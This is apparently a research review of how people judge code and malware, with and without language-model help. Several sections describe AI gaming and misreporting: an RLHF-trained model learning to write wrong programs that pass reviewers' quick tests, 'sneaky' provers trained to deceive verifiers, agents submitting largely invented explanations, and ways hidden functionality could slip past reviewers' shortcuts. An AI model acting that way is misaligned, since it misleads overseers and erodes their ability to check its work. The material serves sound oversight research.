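The experiments with planted vulnerabilities counted only hits and misses. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I'm regretting that I hit run*, also counted false alarms, although their participants judged running software instead of source code. The participants were 12 people without a technical background, 12 with a background in computer science and 12 security professionals. Each used a Windows laptop to decide whether six programs, supposedly from colleagues, were legitimate or malicious. Three were malware, but participants did not know how many to expect. They could run the programs and search the web. In a second session, with six more programs, they also had a tool that showed which files a program opened and which countries it contacted.

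| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Malware judged malicious | 95 of 108 (88%) | 102 of 108 (94%) |
| Harmless software judged malicious | 41 of 108 (38%) | 37 of 108 (34%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) from these totals | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Median time for correct verdicts | 4 min | 4 min |
| Median time for wrong verdicts | 5.5 min | 4 min |

Lit and colleagues call their participants surprisingly good at identifying malware. The participants' sensitivity scores, which account for how readily they called programs malicious, show that they could tell malware from harmless programs. The hit rate alone can overstate this ability, because people who expect malware will catch more of it by calling more programs malicious, and these participants called over a third of the harmless programs malicious. Sensitivity improved in the second session, but the new tool may not be the cause, because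 everyone used it second, after practising on variants of the same malware.

A false-alarm rate of 38% would be hard to manage outside the laboratory. If 10 programs out of 1,000 were malicious and reviewers performed as they did in the first session, they would flag about 9 of the 10 and about 376 harmless programs. Only about one warning in 43 would be correct. Reviewers who saw malware that rarely would probably become less suspicious, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more malware.

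In the first session, about 82% of security professionals' verdicts were correct, compared with about 67% for people without a technical background. The gap almost closed in the second session. Some professionals raised false alarms because they remembered bad experiences with similar software and then looked for evidence to confirm their suspicions.

Time spent on a program was only weakly related to accuracy. Wrong verdicts took somewhat longer in the first session, but the median times were equal in the second. The researchers had suggested spending less than five minutes on each program, which probably narrowed the differences.

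This experiment could also have tested whether people were more confident in their hits than in their false alarms. Lit and colleagues recorded confidence, time and accuracy, but their published results cover only time and accuracy. The participants' spoken comments occasionally indicate how confident they were. One person with a computer science background became more confident that a program was malware the longer it took to start, although some of the harmless programs also started slowly.

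## Reading code with a language model's help

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far read code without a language model. Many reviewers now use one, and models have replaced some reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites a mid-sized company whose managers told developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review rose just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review. Adopting AI doesn't seem to solve the problem, since it was not associated with less difficulty keeping up in the paper's survey. If a model changes how fast and how well people read code, times measured without one may no longer describe an auditor's work.

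### Forty-eight people and two programs

In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues recorded 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts for over 109 hours as they worked out how two compiled programs functioned. The novices averaged two years of reverse engineering experience and the experts six.

The two programs each had 26 functions and about 450 lines of code. RPC was a server that took commands over a network, and Secrets was an encrypted file manager. For both, participants had to explain how an outsider could read a protected file. In RPC, the administrator's name and password are written into the code, and the encryption key depends on the clock, so an attacker can guess it. In Secrets, the command that displays files can show files in other users' folders, and the encryption key depends on only two bytes, so there are only 65,536 possibilities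 to try.

Participants read decompiled code and could not run the programs. Each participant read two programs, one of which, chosen at random, came with a language model's help. With a click they could ask the model to summarise a function, suggest names, recognise a known algorithm, document a library function or look for vulnerabilities. They could also ask it questions in a chat window. The default model was GPT-4o, which is now old. The programs were not deliberately obfuscated, so the experiment measures how far a model makes up for the information that compilation removes.

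Participants then wrote an explanation of how to get at the file. Two researchers awarded one point for each of seven facts, such as the name of a standard algorithm or the weakness of the key, and an eighth for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 98% of the individual points. The main measure divides this score by the time taken:

understanding rate = score / minutes

One point in RPC was for the fixed administrator login. Backdoors often take this form, so this point is the closest the scoring comes to covering hidden functionality, but Basque and colleagues do not report how many people earned it.

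The rate combines time and accuracy in one number, so it has the drawback Feitelson warned about. A participant who finds two of the seven facts in 20 minutes has a rate of 0.10 facts per minute, while one who finds all seven in 100 minutes has a rate of only 0.07, even though an auditor should prefer the second result. Participants also chose when to stop, so giving up early did not necessarily lower their rate.

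Time alone would have been a worse measure. Experts and novices spent almost the same time on a program, 67 and 70 minutes on average, but the experts scored 4.8 points and the novices 3.1.

### What novices gained and experts did not

With the model's help, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute. The improvement, about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates, was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Novices' rate was no longer significantly different from experts'. Experts improved only marginally, and their gain could easily be due to chance.

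The paper also gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the improvement far smaller. That figure probably includes the sessions with a model, because the "unaided" scores printed alongside it (3.12 for novices and 4.79 for experts) match the averages for all sessions, and 0.06 is about midway between 0.04 and 0.07. The 98% therefore looks sound as a change in the rate. But Basque and colleagues do not give separate scores for sessions with and without the model, so novices may have understood more, stopped sooner, or both, which are very different outcomes for an audit.

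Experts with the model spent much less time than those without it on four functions that implement standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, which turns text back into binary data. The abstract gives the gain as up to 2.4 times faster. On two functions written specially for these programs, experts with the model took at least three times as long, and they returned to one of the two far more often. The timings could mean that they spent the time they had saved on the harder code, or that the model's answers kept them going over the same code without making progress.

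The model's suggested names were also more accurate for standard code than for custom code. For 13 functions with known algorithms, 85% of its names had the right meaning, compared with 66% of the names people chose. Basque and colleagues call this difference significant, though the p-value they print is 0.4. For the other 37 functions, 57% of the model's names and 65% of people's were right, which is not a clear difference. A hidden function could use standard encryption, but its purpose would lie in the custom code around it, where the model was less reliable.

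Experts ended up with 84 names, comments and types per program with the model and 54 without it, while novices ended up with 67 and 41. People who added more of these by hand tended to score higher on understanding, but the number added by the model was unrelated to the score. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name forces a reader to commit to an idea of what the function does, though people may also rename things because they have already understood them. Readers also did better when they asked for a summary and then renamed the function themselves.

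The ten participants with the highest rates asked the model about half as many questions per function as the ten with the lowest, and most of the top ten asked only on their first visit to a function. This is weak evidence that asking early helps, because people also ask again when they are stuck.

### Flaws that were not there

Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, 10 from sessions with a model and 10 from sessions without. The model did not visibly make misunderstandings more common, but it did introduce a kind of error that nobody made without it. Three participants reported that RPC had a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, when it had none. In all three cases the model had suggested the flaw, each time in a different function, and the participants spent more than twice the usual time on those functions.

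In an audit, the three invented overflows would be false alarms that take a lot of time to rule out. Participants who used the vulnerability search more also tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.35). But they made only 34 such requests in the experiment, and some may have turned to the search because they were already lost, so the correlation is poor evidence that the search lowered their scores. The invented overflows are better evidence of harm because the reports can be traced to the model's answers.

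One expert admitted to working faster and less carefully with the model and missing important details. It is unknown how often this happened, because a low score doesn't show what caused it.

### When a tool supplies the wrong name

Yang and colleagues tested whether people read decompiled code better with help from DIRTY, a machine-learning tool that guesses the original programmer's variable names and types. Their 40 participants, 30 of them students, answered two questions about each of four decompiled functions of up to 50 lines. For each function, participants were randomly assigned to see either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with DIRTY's names and types.

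The annotations made no significant difference to accuracy or time. In the statistical model, they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.93 (95% confidence interval about 0.60 to 1.45) and added an estimated 26 seconds (interval −7 to 59). These data fit a moderate benefit and a moderate harm equally well. Participants still clearly preferred DIRTY's variable names, but not its types.

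Results for one function explain how good names can do harm. It walks through a tree of data and calls another function on each item. In simplified form, DIRTY's version looked like this:

```c
postorder(tree *t, void *e, cmpfn *cmp) {
    ...
    ret = e(cmp, t);
    ...
}
```

The heading suggests that the code calls `cmp`, but the line below calls `e` and passes `cmp` to it as an argument. DIRTY's labels were sensible, but two of them were on the wrong arguments. Almost everyone who saw the plain version matched the arguments to their purposes correctly, while nearly half of those who saw the annotated version got it wrong (p = 0.01). In explaining their answers, those who were right mostly cited how the code used each value, and those who were wrong cited the names and types.

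DIRTY's mistake is more dangerous than the random names in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, because each of DIRTY's labels is plausible and describes something the function contains. A model's explanation that misplaces one detail would presumably be dangerous for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues also tested the scores that developers of such tools use instead of human readers. These scores measure how closely the suggested names resemble the original ones, for example by counting shared fragments of text. If the scores worked, people would answer more accurately and quickly on functions with higher scores. Three of the standard scores had no significant correlation with accuracy, one had a weak positive correlation (0.23), and another had a weak negative one (−0.22). For most of the scores, higher values went with longer answer times.

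This is a fairly weak reason to distrust the scores, because there are only four functions and so each score has only four values. Three of the scores have the same correlation with time to four decimal places, most likely because they rank the functions in the same order. The correlations also use accuracy on the annotated code rather than the improvement over the plain version, so they do not separate the effect of the names from anything else that may make a function hard.

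### Whether readers can tell how much a model helped

After the experiment by Basque and colleagues, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that the model had helped them understand functions faster, and 34 agreed that they were more confident in their solution with it. At least 20 of the 24 experts must have agreed that it made them faster, yet the experts' understanding rate had hardly changed. They were partly right, since they did get through the standard algorithms faster. But a reader who notices the quick successes and forgets the long detours will overrate the model's help.

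White, Rose and colleagues (2026) measured effort more directly in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*. They gave 20 students six Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines. For half of the programs, students could consult the chatbot Gemini on a second screen while reading. After reading each program, they answered four questions about it without the chatbot. Throughout, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and students had to press a button on their finger in response. The more a task occupies people, the longer they take to press. Researchers use the same method to measure how distracted drivers are.

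Students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had Gemini. The researchers excluded the moments when students were typing, because typing itself would have delayed their reactions. The difference was 12.7% while students were reading and 6.9% during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available. White and colleagues suggest that students who had relied on the chatbot understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. The students may also just have been more tired.

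After each program, students rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and the difficulty of the task on a single scale. Neither rating changed significantly. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, because students worked harder without noticing it but did not report that the work felt easier. With 20 students, the study could have missed a modest change in the ratings.

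The extra effort did not visibly improve or harm understanding. Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without, but at least half of the quizzes in each condition had perfect scores, so the questions were too easy to reveal much of a difference. Reading time can't show whether understanding changed either, because the researchers set a minimum and a maximum for it. Slower reactions might reflect deeper engagement, though about a quarter of the students said they let the chatbot's explanation replace most of their own reading. One of them reported missing vital information as a result.

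*REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that is closer to an audit. Students had three hours to work out the purpose of a program they knew was malicious. The program secretly planted evidence against whoever ran it. In the fictional scenario students were given, mentioning small mammals was illegal, and the program wrote squirrel-related addresses into the browser history, created an account called "squirrellover" and saved a manifesto in disguised text.

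The researchers analysed 43 of the 63 students who consented, excluding those who left the survey empty or had done badly in earlier assignments. One group had comments and a chatbot from a small general coding model. A second group had comments and a chatbot from REx86, a version of that model with extra training on assembly language. A third group had no model.

| Help | Found the program's intent | Average rating of help with single lines (−2 to 2) |
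|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | |
| General model | 31% | −0.39 |
| REx86 | 53% | 0.50 |

Students rated REx86 significantly higher than the general model for help with individual lines, but not for help with the program as a whole. The difference in success could be due to chance. The reported percentages correspond to 8 of 15 students succeeding with REx86, 5 of 16 with the general model and 3 of 9 alone. Lea and colleagues print a p-value of 0.916 for the comparison between REx86 and no model, but this is the p-value for the hypothesis that REx86 made students less successful. For the intended hypothesis, that REx86 made them more successful, it is about 0.30. The experiment is too small to show whether either model helped, but it gives a further reason to distinguish between feeling that you follow each line and being able to say what a program is for.

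These results bear only indirectly on confidence as a measure, because they concern related feelings, such as preference, effort and satisfaction with a tool, and none of the experiments tests calibration. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people who answered wrongly tended to rate DIRTY's types as more helpful, but the correlation was only about 0.10. On one function, however, readers did better with types that many of them said had hindered them.

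Confidence did rise with accuracy in the malware experiment by Yakdan and colleagues, where the clearer code was also usually correct. All these results may be explained by readers feeling sure when code is easy to follow. Their confidence is then informative as long as whatever makes the code easy to follow is correct, but a model's explanation makes code easier to follow even when the explanation is wrong. Reviewers who use one should therefore be asked how sure they are of a specific finding and what in the code supports it, because a general sense of understanding may come from the explanation.

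### Models that read without a person

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine language models working as agents, so each model chose which functions to open and when to stop. The agents used the same analysis software as the earlier participants and could not run the programs either. Each model tried each program five times. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored each explanation out of seven and agreed with human markers on 94.5% of a sample of points.

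| Reader | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |

On both programs, Doria and colleagues could rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3 scored more than one point below the ten best people. These models took about 11 minutes per program. The best people took 75 minutes for RPC, about seven times as long, and 47 minutes for Secrets, about four times as long.

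The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way, since the ten people were picked for doing well on these same programs. It may also overstate how well people do unaided, because Doria and colleagues picked the ten from all 48 participants, about half of whom would have had a model's help on any given program. However, the programs' source code was public before some of the models finished training, so the models may have seen it. Both programs are also small. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that the whole decompiled code of 39% of Windows applications, but only 2% of Linux system programs, would be too large even for a model that can take in a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once.

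An agent's time is a poor guide to what people find hard. The three best models spent almost equal time on the two programs, while the best people took over 50% longer on RPC than on the other program. A finished report also doesn't prove that an agent read anything. Seventeen runs scored zero, and in 12 of these the model made at most two useful requests to the analysis software before submitting a full explanation, most of it invented. Only open-weight models did this, and one open-weight model, Kimi K3, was among the best overall.

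People and the strong agents also read differently. In RPC, both eventually opened over 90% of the functions, but 86% of the best human readers' function views were returns to functions they had already seen, compared with 8% for the agents. People followed the calls, while agents mostly jumped between functions that do not call each other. Returning to functions is part of what makes human reading slow, so reading times partly measure how much a person can hold in mind. An agent that keeps everything it has opened in its working memory avoids almost all of that difficulty.

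A variation on the experiment matters more for audits, because the reviewer normally has the source code. When the software returned original source code instead of decompiled code, the three strong agents opened fewer functions (65% instead of 89% in RPC, and 33% instead of 73% in Secrets) and scored practically the same. Reading fewer functions is efficient when the task is to find a way to one file. If the task were to establish that the program does nothing else, the agents would have left two-thirds of the functions in Secrets unread, and a score for understanding the main route would not reflect that.

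### What a reading time measures when a model has done part of the reading

Without a model, the time a person needs to reach a correct answer is roughly the time they need to understand the code. With a model, it also includes writing questions, reading replies and deciding whether to believe them, while the replies replace some of the person's own work of understanding the code. If a reviewer approves a file after five minutes with a model's summary, the code may be simple, the summary may be a good account of difficult code, or the summary may have left out the one line that matters, and the time alone doesn't show which.

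Help from a model can also change how people divide their time without changing the total. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports a trial in which some security analysts could see an AI agent's verdicts while sorting emails. Those analysts spent 53% more time on each malicious email, but about the same time overall, so measuring only total time would have missed the difference. Time measurements can also miss a decline in performance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that language models had a negative effect on the inspection of requirements, the documents that state what software should do, although using ChatGPT did not significantly change how long the inspection took.

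The time a person takes to read code with a model's help can still be useful if the experimenter also records which code the person opened, what the model told them about it and whether that was true. The truth of the explanation is the easiest of these to control. Researchers could give some readers a correct explanation of a function and others one with a single plausible error, as DIRTY did by accident, then compare how long each group reads and how many notice the error. Readers who check the explanation against the code should slow down when the two conflict, while those who don't check should take the same time with both explanations. Equal times would therefore be a warning sign, even if both groups finished quickly.

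Times from older experiments also need careful interpretation, because a model can now propose new names in seconds, which makes renaming less effective than it was in the Java experiments. The proposed names are more reliable for standard algorithms, so the delay from renaming has probably shrunk most for code that a reviewer could have looked up anyway. A reviewer who uses the new names to read custom code may read faster but make more mistakes.

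## People judging programs that a model wrote

In nearly all the experiments so far, people wrote the code, even when a model helped others read it. Model-written code raises a further worry because developers often train models to produce what human raters approve of. A model could therefore learn to write programs that win approval whether or not they work.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had human reviewers judge programs that a model wrote. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. The result is early and comes from a small model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder.

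### A reward that imitates a hurried reviewer

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a model to predict them, so they first ran a pilot study of how reviewers work. Reviewers mostly ran simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore gave the program-writing model one point if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and nothing otherwise. They counted a test as simpler if more of the model's earlier programs had passed it.

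The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles with about 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its puzzle's tests. The two-test reward approximated reviewers' verdicts well. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two reviewers (0.63) and higher than the correlation between reviewers' verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

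One of the puzzles shows how a wrong program can earn the reward. People queue for a cinema ticket that costs 25 roubles, each holding a single note of 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no change and must serve everyone in order. Is that possible? Here is a wrong answer, written for illustration:

```python
def can_serve(queue):
    for i, note in enumerate(queue):
        if note > 25 and 25 not in queue[:i]:
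            return "NO"
    return "YES"
```

The program checks whether anyone further ahead paid with a 25, but not whether the clerk still has that note. It correctly answers "YES" for the queue 25, 25, 50 and "NO" for 50, 25. It wrongly answers "YES" for 25, 50, 50, where the clerk gives the only 25 to the second customer and has no change for the third. Someone who reads the code and thinks about what is in the clerk's till will probably see the mistake, but running tests reveals it only if one of the test queues triggers it.

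### What ten reviewers missed

Wen and colleagues hired 20 students of computer science and electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, and kept the ten who did not cheat or work carelessly in a practice round. These ten judged programs for 250 problems, with ten minutes per program. They could run each program on inputs they chose. The interface stopped them from copying the code, to make it harder to ask a chatbot about it. Some programs came from the model before it was trained on the reward and others from after, and the reviewers did not know which.

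Reviewers rated their confidence that a program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so a reviewer who was unsure and chose 50% counted as rejecting the program.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts on all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

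Training hardly changed the share of programs that were correct. Wen and colleagues call the approvals in the second row false positives because "correct" is their positive verdict, but an auditor looking for faults would call them misses. This row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a different mix of problems.

The reviewers seem to have become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, not just more lenient. Approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and wrong verdicts by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed about the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs, and reviewers must have rejected correct programs about as often as before. The hit rate, the share of incorrect programs they rejected, fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. With a steady false-alarm rate, that fall lowers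 the sensitivity index d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, by about 0.5.

As with the layered C programs, the difficulty showed up in reviewers' accuracy and hardly at all in their times. Wen and colleagues point out that reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the extra errors. But the time limit left little room for an increase. Reviewers had 600 seconds and were already using 540 on average, so even programs that needed twice the effort could have raised the average by no more than a minute.

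### What the confidence ratings can tell

Reviewers were 75% confident, rather than 100%, in most of the additional misses. Wen and colleagues suggest that they knew the puzzles were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

The payments make these confidence ratings hard to interpret. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" always earned $2. Someone with an even chance of being right would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities. The ratings therefore cannot be used to test calibration, although they were collected in the right form for it.

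Still, the reviewers who chose 75% probably had real doubts, since certainty paid better. A company that accepted only fully confident approvals would have let through fewer of the extra faulty programs, but it would also have sent more sound ones back for another look.

### From reading to testing

The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named functions that each do one part of the job). They also had more branches and so a higher cyclomatic complexity. In one example, the untrained model put its main decision in a function called `check`, where reviewers easily found the mistake. The trained model solved the same problem with nested loops and conditions and no helper functions. Reviewers gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, and the program passed all the tests they used. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem, while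 the untrained model's program, which reviewers rejected, passed 58.3%.

The untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, whereas the trained model's incorrect programs could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. The trained model had never seen these tests, but it had apparently learned to pass the kind of test that people tend to write in a hurry.

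Training also removed some of the clues that reviewers used as shortcuts. Many began by looking for code likely to fail at the edges of its input, such as a line that reads the item two places back in a list without checking that two earlier items exist. The untrained model wrote such a line for the cinema puzzle, and reviewers rejected the program. Wen and colleagues say the line would cause an out-of-range error, but Python counts negative positions from the end of the list, so the program would have read the wrong customer's note instead of stopping. The program was wrong either way, so a reviewer could correctly reject it without working out exactly what the code did.

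In this experiment, the trained model's faults were harder to expose with simple tests and its code was harder to read, so the rise in misses does not measure how much dense code alone hinders a reviewer. Obfuscation experiments change only readability. To isolate its effect here, researchers could rewrite the trained model's programs with clear structure and helper functions, leave every fault in place, and see how many more the reviewers catch.

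### How much weight the result can bear

Only ten people reviewed the programs, which is a very small sample. Nine of them made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, and a test of the average increase gave p = 0.049, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is slightly stronger if we count only whether each reviewer made more or fewer mistakes. If both were equally likely, at least nine of the ten would change in the same direction only about 2% of the time. All the programs came from one small model, so they show little about how common dense code is in current models' output.

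The faults were ordinary mistakes that made each program fail at its stated job, and the reviewers had a full description of that job to test against. A program with a hidden function may do its stated job perfectly and pass the full set of tests. The reviewers also knew they were looking for errors, which probably made them more alert than developers reviewing without a warning.

Wen and colleagues found some evidence that accidental and deliberate faults can differ in kind. They tested a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a secret cue appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test reward. People may not share the detector's weaknesses, but the result suggests that a method that catches one kind of fault may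 miss the other.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) question how the researchers trained the model. They examined the code behind the experiments and found that it cut off the descriptions of about a third of the programming problems and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They point out that penalizing programs that exceed the limit encourages dense code, so the limit could explain some of the loss of readability.

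But the critics did not rerun the programming experiment. In another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programs.

Another experiment by Wen and colleagues supports that view. They trained a version of the model to pass every test instead of the two simplest, and reviewers judged its programs for 160 of the problems. More of the programs were correct, and reviewers' misses increased much less than after the two-test training. If this version had the same length limit, as seems likely, the limit alone cannot explain why reviewers missed so much more after the two-test training.

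The critique weakens the other half of the paper more. In that half, a model answered questions about long stories and people judged its arguments. The model's input usually contained too little of the story to determine the answer, and the reward system's input contained none of it. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two versions of this experiment with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had barely changed. They did not repeat the part with human judges. In their reply, the original researchers defend the setup as realistic, because shortened inputs are common in practice and people with little time cannot check long documents either.

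The programming result is therefore weaker, but still reasonable, evidence that a model rewarded for passing a reviewer's quick checks can become harder for that reviewer to judge. It is a poor basis for estimating how large the effect would be with a well-built training system.

### School mathematics in 45 seconds

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to make a model's work easier to check. They used school mathematics problems instead of code and measured legibility by how accurately people could judge a written solution within 45 seconds. Seventy-five people made about 16,000 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, so approving everything would score 50%.

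Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model only to reach the right final answer. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, often worked through the problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. People judged these solutions less accurately and took longer to label them correctly. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from less heavily trained versions. Both time and accuracy reflected the difficulty here, although the times exclude incorrect judgements.

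This seems to conflict with the result for programs, where training on full correctness did relatively little harm to reviewers' judgement. The difference may be that the reward in the mathematics experiment depended only on the final answer, so the model could write any working. A test runs the program itself, so the steps are less free to diverge from the result. But tests don't check names, layout or structure, so those could still diverge.

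To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. It was rewarded most for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. Each round, they added the latest deceptive solutions to the verifier's training data, so the prover had to find new ways to deceive it.

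Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover had about half the accuracy gain that training on answers alone had produced. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost half a legibility tax.

A verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one ten times smaller made the training unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. A small model can apparently stand in for a human reader, but only if it is neither too weak nor too capable.

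The sneaky solutions resemble hidden functionality more closely because the prover wrote them to deceive. OpenAI gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In an early sneaky solution, the prover calculated 5 × 9 as 36, which a reader can catch without looking at the problem. Two rounds later, the prover wrote that Shawna was three times Aliya's age but multiplied Aliya's age by five. The arithmetic was correct, so a reader had to compare the calculation with the description to see the error.

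People judged the sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot study with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or tiredness affected the results. Practice would have hidden some of the decline, while tiredness could have produced it.

Later work suggests that solutions can be made more readable without becoming less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver model only to find the right answer, then had a translator model rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained much as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs. Kim and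 Lee observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but they did not test them on people, so it is unknown whether the translations were easier for a human to judge.

Translating programs would be harder, because a readable version would have to behave the same way as the original on every input, whereas Kim and Lee counted a translation as faithful if it gave the same final answer. Otherwise an auditor could approve a clean translation while the company ran an original with a hidden function. The company could avoid that problem by running the translation instead, if it worked well enough.

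### How developers check what agents write

The reviewers' only task in these experiments was to judge one program or solution. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents, which are models that plan and carry out programming tasks with little help. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most used agents every day.

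Developers did much of their supervision before the agent wrote any code. They listed things it must not delete, agreed on a plan with it, and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Few watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning without being prompted. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long.

Afterwards, they reviewed the result, but the amount they read varied greatly. One developer approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would expect an explanation of how it worked. Another went through the changed files one by one, starting with the most important parts. For prototypes, some let the agent work freely and checked little beyond whether the program worked.

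Developers found that code they had not written took longer to understand, and there was a lot of it. One spent a long time studying a program just to change something like a font size. If a developer asked the agent to fix a mistake, it might also change other parts of the code, and the developer would have to review everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

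- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations or the headings of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject or the programming language well.

Each shortcut saves time on code that hides nothing, but hidden functionality could get past all four. It would not appear in the plan, ordinary tests might never trigger it, and it could sit inside a function with a sensible heading. The model in the programming experiment had also learned to exploit reviewers' use of tests. Those reviewers at least wrote their own tests, whereas one of the developers asked the agent to run the tests and show the results.

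The fourth shortcut is the hardest to avoid, because a reviewer may not know what to check. One developer who had known Go for a month or less released a feature written in it after reading every line and thinking it looked fine. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, but agreement is useful evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

The interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts fail, because the researchers did not check any of the code and developers may have described their reviewing as more careful than it was. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks that took about a minute or less. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that this made it easier to review the results and to leave the agent unwatched. With longer tasks, developers would have more code to read and more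 reason to skim it.

### Whether reviewers know what they have understood

Developers who take shortcuts have to judge when they have understood enough to stop. Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that their sense of having understood enough is a poor guide. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand soon find out whether they understand it, because their changes will usually fail if they don't. When an agent makes the change and the automatic tests pass, nothing forces a reviewer to find out, so they can approve the code while wrongly believing they understand it.

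Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, draws on findings from psychology. People with little skill tend to overestimate their performance, because they need the same skill to judge it. People also overestimate how well they can explain the workings of everyday things such as can openers and sewing machines, and Spinellis expects the same to be true of algorithms and software designs. People who use automated systems also tend to accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems that the system did not report. A hidden function would be one of these unreported problems, since the model's summary would not mention it.

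The essay offers no new measurements of people reading code, and part of its argument applies equally to code written by people. Someone reviewing a colleague's code hasn't had to make it run either, and in the experiments on ordinary code, reviewers missed many flaws. But the colleague probably had to understand the code to write it, whereas when an agent writes the code, possibly nobody has understood it.

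Spinellis also argues that a model's faults are hard to see because it generates the most probable text, which makes wrong code look plausible. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Their model already generated probable text before it was rewarded for passing simple tests, and reviewers caught most of its mistakes then. Its faults became much harder to find after that training.

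Reviewers' feeling of understanding is of some use, since those who approved faulty programs often admitted some doubt. But passed tests, like a model's fluent explanation, can make reviewers feel sure of code they have not understood.

Companies could restore some of the check that Spinellis says is missing by asking reviewers, before they approve a change, to predict what the program will do with an unusual input or to alter one behaviour without changing the others. Students in the obfuscation experiments did the same tasks. Failure is hard to mistake for understanding, but success shows only that the reviewer understood the code that the task required them to read.

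## Features of AI-written code that would change the measurements

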